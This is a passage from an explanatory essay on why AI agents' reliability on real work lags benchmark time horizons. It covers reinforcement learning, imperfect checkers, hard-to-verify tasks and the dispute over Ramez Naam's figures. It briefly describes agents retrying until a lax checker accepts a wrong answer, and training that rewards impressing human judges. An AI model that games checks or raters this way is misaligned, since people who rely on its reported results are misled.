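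The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, but the test also has too little early data to rule out a speed-up.

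### How models become more reliable

Reinforcement learning can turn occasional successes into regular ones by reinforcing each success. Suppose a model attempts a problem 64 times and a program marks each attempt as right or wrong. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, it produces about six correct solutions to learn from. At a 0.1% success rate, there is a 94% chance that all 64 attempts fail and the model learns nothing from that problem. This gives good reason to expect faster progress on work that models already do unreliably than on work they can't do at all. Developers can sometimes help a model get started by setting easier problems first or giving partial credit.

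Progress from reinforcement learning may slow down. Developers could scale it up quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power, but another tenfold increase is expensive once that share is large. ryan_greenblatt notes that by August 2025, companies had already scaled it up a great deal without a very large jump in ability.

Longer reasoning also improves reliability, because it lets a model break a calculation into smaller steps, compare approaches and reconsider an answer before acting on it. Sinha and colleagues found that it can remove the tendency to repeat earlier mistakes. But it can't supply a missing fact. The bookkeeping agent that never opened the document about the law firm's costs could have reasoned longer about the zero balance and still missed the error. Long reasoning also costs money, especially with many agents at work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run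 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

Tools help by taking over steps that a model might get wrong. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each of 100 independent steps has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. If a spreadsheet does 90 of those steps perfectly, the chance rises to 90%, although the model is no better. Memory can help in a similar way by storing a tested procedure or a customer's preference, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. The benefit depends on what the agent chooses to write down, and making that choice well is also the main difficulty in continual learning.

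No tool prevents every mistake, so an agent also has to repair some. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced METR's time horizons, observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing steps together than with the skills needed for single steps. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes would let an agent finish tasks about ten times as long, but some mistakes are hard to notice. For example, a bad hiring decision may produce no sign of trouble for months.

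### Repeated attempts with a checker

An unreliable model can still produce reliable results if it tries many times and something picks out a correct answer. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%

But somebody has to recognise the right answer among about 45 wrong ones. Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer and also a share f of wrong ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

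share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 10% of a model's attempts are right, and a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then in 1,000 attempts it would accept 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted answers would be right. If only 1% of the attempts were right, the checker would accept 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so 17% of the accepted answers would be right.

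| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, at 10% success per attempt | At 1% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |

A weaker model needs a better checker. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the checker can accept only about one in 900 wrong answers if the model succeeds 10% of the time, and about one in 10,000 if it succeeds 1% of the time. A proof checker can meet this standard, but a person skimming reports probably can't. An automated judge can also fall far short. The one the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so people rejected roughly two-thirds or more of the projects it accepted.

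The check also has to be quick. At a 1% success rate, a model needs an average of 100 attempts to produce one right answer. An accountant who took 15 minutes to check each attempt would spend 25 hours finding it, and might have been better off doing the job herself.

The 99.5% figure is also too optimistic for most real work, because a language model that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model accounts for this by allowing results on the same task to be correlated. If the average success rate were 10% and the correlation 0.5, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 37%.

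On a task the model can never solve, more attempts do harm because each one gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers has a 92% chance of accepting at least one out of 50. An agent that keeps trying until something passes will therefore usually submit a wrong answer to a task it can't do.

### Work that is harder to practise

A program can score a coding attempt within minutes, but nobody can score a new research direction that quickly. Newsroom America cites new research directions as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply because success is slow to confirm or poorly defined. A developer can deal with slow feedback by running many trials at once, but waiting longer doesn't help if the result is ambiguous. For example, a firm's sales may rise after it adopts a model's strategy because the strategy was good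 or because a competitor closed.

Developers can instead use people's opinions as the score, but training then rewards whatever impresses the judges. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the model's proposals that reviewers liked best tended to become less exciting projects, so a model trained on such ratings could get better at writing proposals without getting better at research.

Tacit knowledge is another obstacle, since a model can't learn from what nobody has recorded. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten know-how and familiarity with existing code, and it designs its tasks to need none of these. Agents could pick up some of this background as firms give them more access to messages and files, so this obstacle may partly disappear. Learning the rest may require practice, or a colleague willing to answer questions.

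Physical trials add the cost of equipment and materials. Spending more can shorten the wait somewhat by running trials in parallel. Ten test rigs each running one trial a day could match the 3,000 simulated flights of Simonds's small rocket-design model in ten months. This is feasible for small parts but not for warships, and each destructive test requires a new item to test.

Some work provides too few cases for a model to learn from, or for an evaluator to check whether it has learned. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 successes in a row. A software company can run 300 tests in an afternoon, but 300 month-end closes at one firm would take 25 years. Testing at many firms at once would be faster, if their accounts were similar enough for the results to apply to each firm. Wars and financial crises are even rarer, and past ones may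 be a poor guide to future ones.

A model has to be more reliable when its mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent saves a firm $200 each time it does a job correctly and costs it $10,000 each time it makes a mistake that nobody catches. The firm loses money unless the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time. An agent with an 80% success rate would lose an average of $1,840 a job. When mistakes could do serious harm, agents also can't improve through practice, because nobody lets a beginner learn by trial and error on live patients or a working power grid.

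Military engineering often has all of these obstacles, while competition mathematics has almost none. Bookkeeping falls in between, because its results can be checked but each firm has unwritten habits and produces few examples. The gap is therefore likely to close much sooner in some kinds of work than in others, even for the same model.

### The dispute over real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks no longer reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates for the companies' own models are 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

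Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. The real-world horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because a program has to mark them, and leave out the mess of real jobs. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

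OpenAI's October success rates, 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. If typical tasks in these ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of the kind METR uses passes through both points. The same calculation works for March.

| Calculated from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
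| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, but it is sensitive to small changes in the data because it applies to tasks far shorter than those used to calculate it. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been two percentage points higher or lower, the 80% horizon would have been about 10 or 24 minutes. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have made it grow almost fourfold. Both results support Naam's claim that the difference is widening, although researchers also delegated harder tasks over the year, which would hide some of the improvement.

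According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported a difference in the same direction, with its models doing worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam takes his Google figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. A separate safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that humans remain involved, although some parts are becoming automated. This is consistent with a short horizon, but it can't confirm a ratio of 41 because it concerns the pace of research as a whole.

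### Replies to Naam

Naam's critics question his choice of index. He bases his benchmark figures on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Converting that scale to hours requires estimating how the index relates to METR's time horizons, using models that have both. That relation is least certain for the strongest models, whose horizons METR's older tasks could not measure reliably.

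The index may exaggerate the difference but can't account for all of it. METR's 80% estimate for Mythos Preview in May, which involved no conversion, was 3.1 hours. That is still about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, although Mythos Preview is another company's model.

Another reply is that some tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, for instance because a file is missing or the idea can't work. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, an agent that did everything else perfectly would only just meet an 80% standard, however short the tasks were.

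If 10% of the tasks in both ranges were impossible, recalculating the October figures without them would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 26. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to about 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore make the difference look almost three times as large as it is, but not 33 times.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold differences, which use the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold differences, which compare each company's internal results with estimates for its own models.

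Anthropic's internal figures would help settle the matter, but the company has published less than OpenAI. It said the evidence it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The redacted evidence might not have settled the dispute, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

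The human times may also refer to people with different experience. METR's times are how long a newcomer would need, while an OpenAI researcher estimating a job's length may have in mind a colleague who knows the code. If newcomers need three times as long, a 33-fold difference in hours is only an 11-fold difference in the amount of work.

These corrections may overlap, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Together, they suggest that 33 overstates how much harder real work is for models. But even with a tenfold difference, an agent with an eight-hour horizon on a benchmark would have a horizon of less than an hour on the job.

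### How long the difference could last

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If horizons in real work and on benchmarks both doubled every 3.6 months, real-work horizons would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. The ratio between the two would still be 33, even though agents had become far more useful.

Performance on real work seems to be improving more slowly than that. In the rough calculation for OpenAI, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which would lengthen the delay from 18 months to about 25. The 80% horizon hardly grew in the same calculation. At that rate the delay would be nearly eight years, but two uncertain estimates are not enough to support a forecast that long.

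AI could also speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when AI abilities improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

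Google found no significant acceleration, so such a forecast may not hold for every company. Faster AI research would help most with work that models can practise on a computer. A defence ministry would still have to wait for an aircraft's first flight, though better simulations might reduce the number of flights it needs after that.
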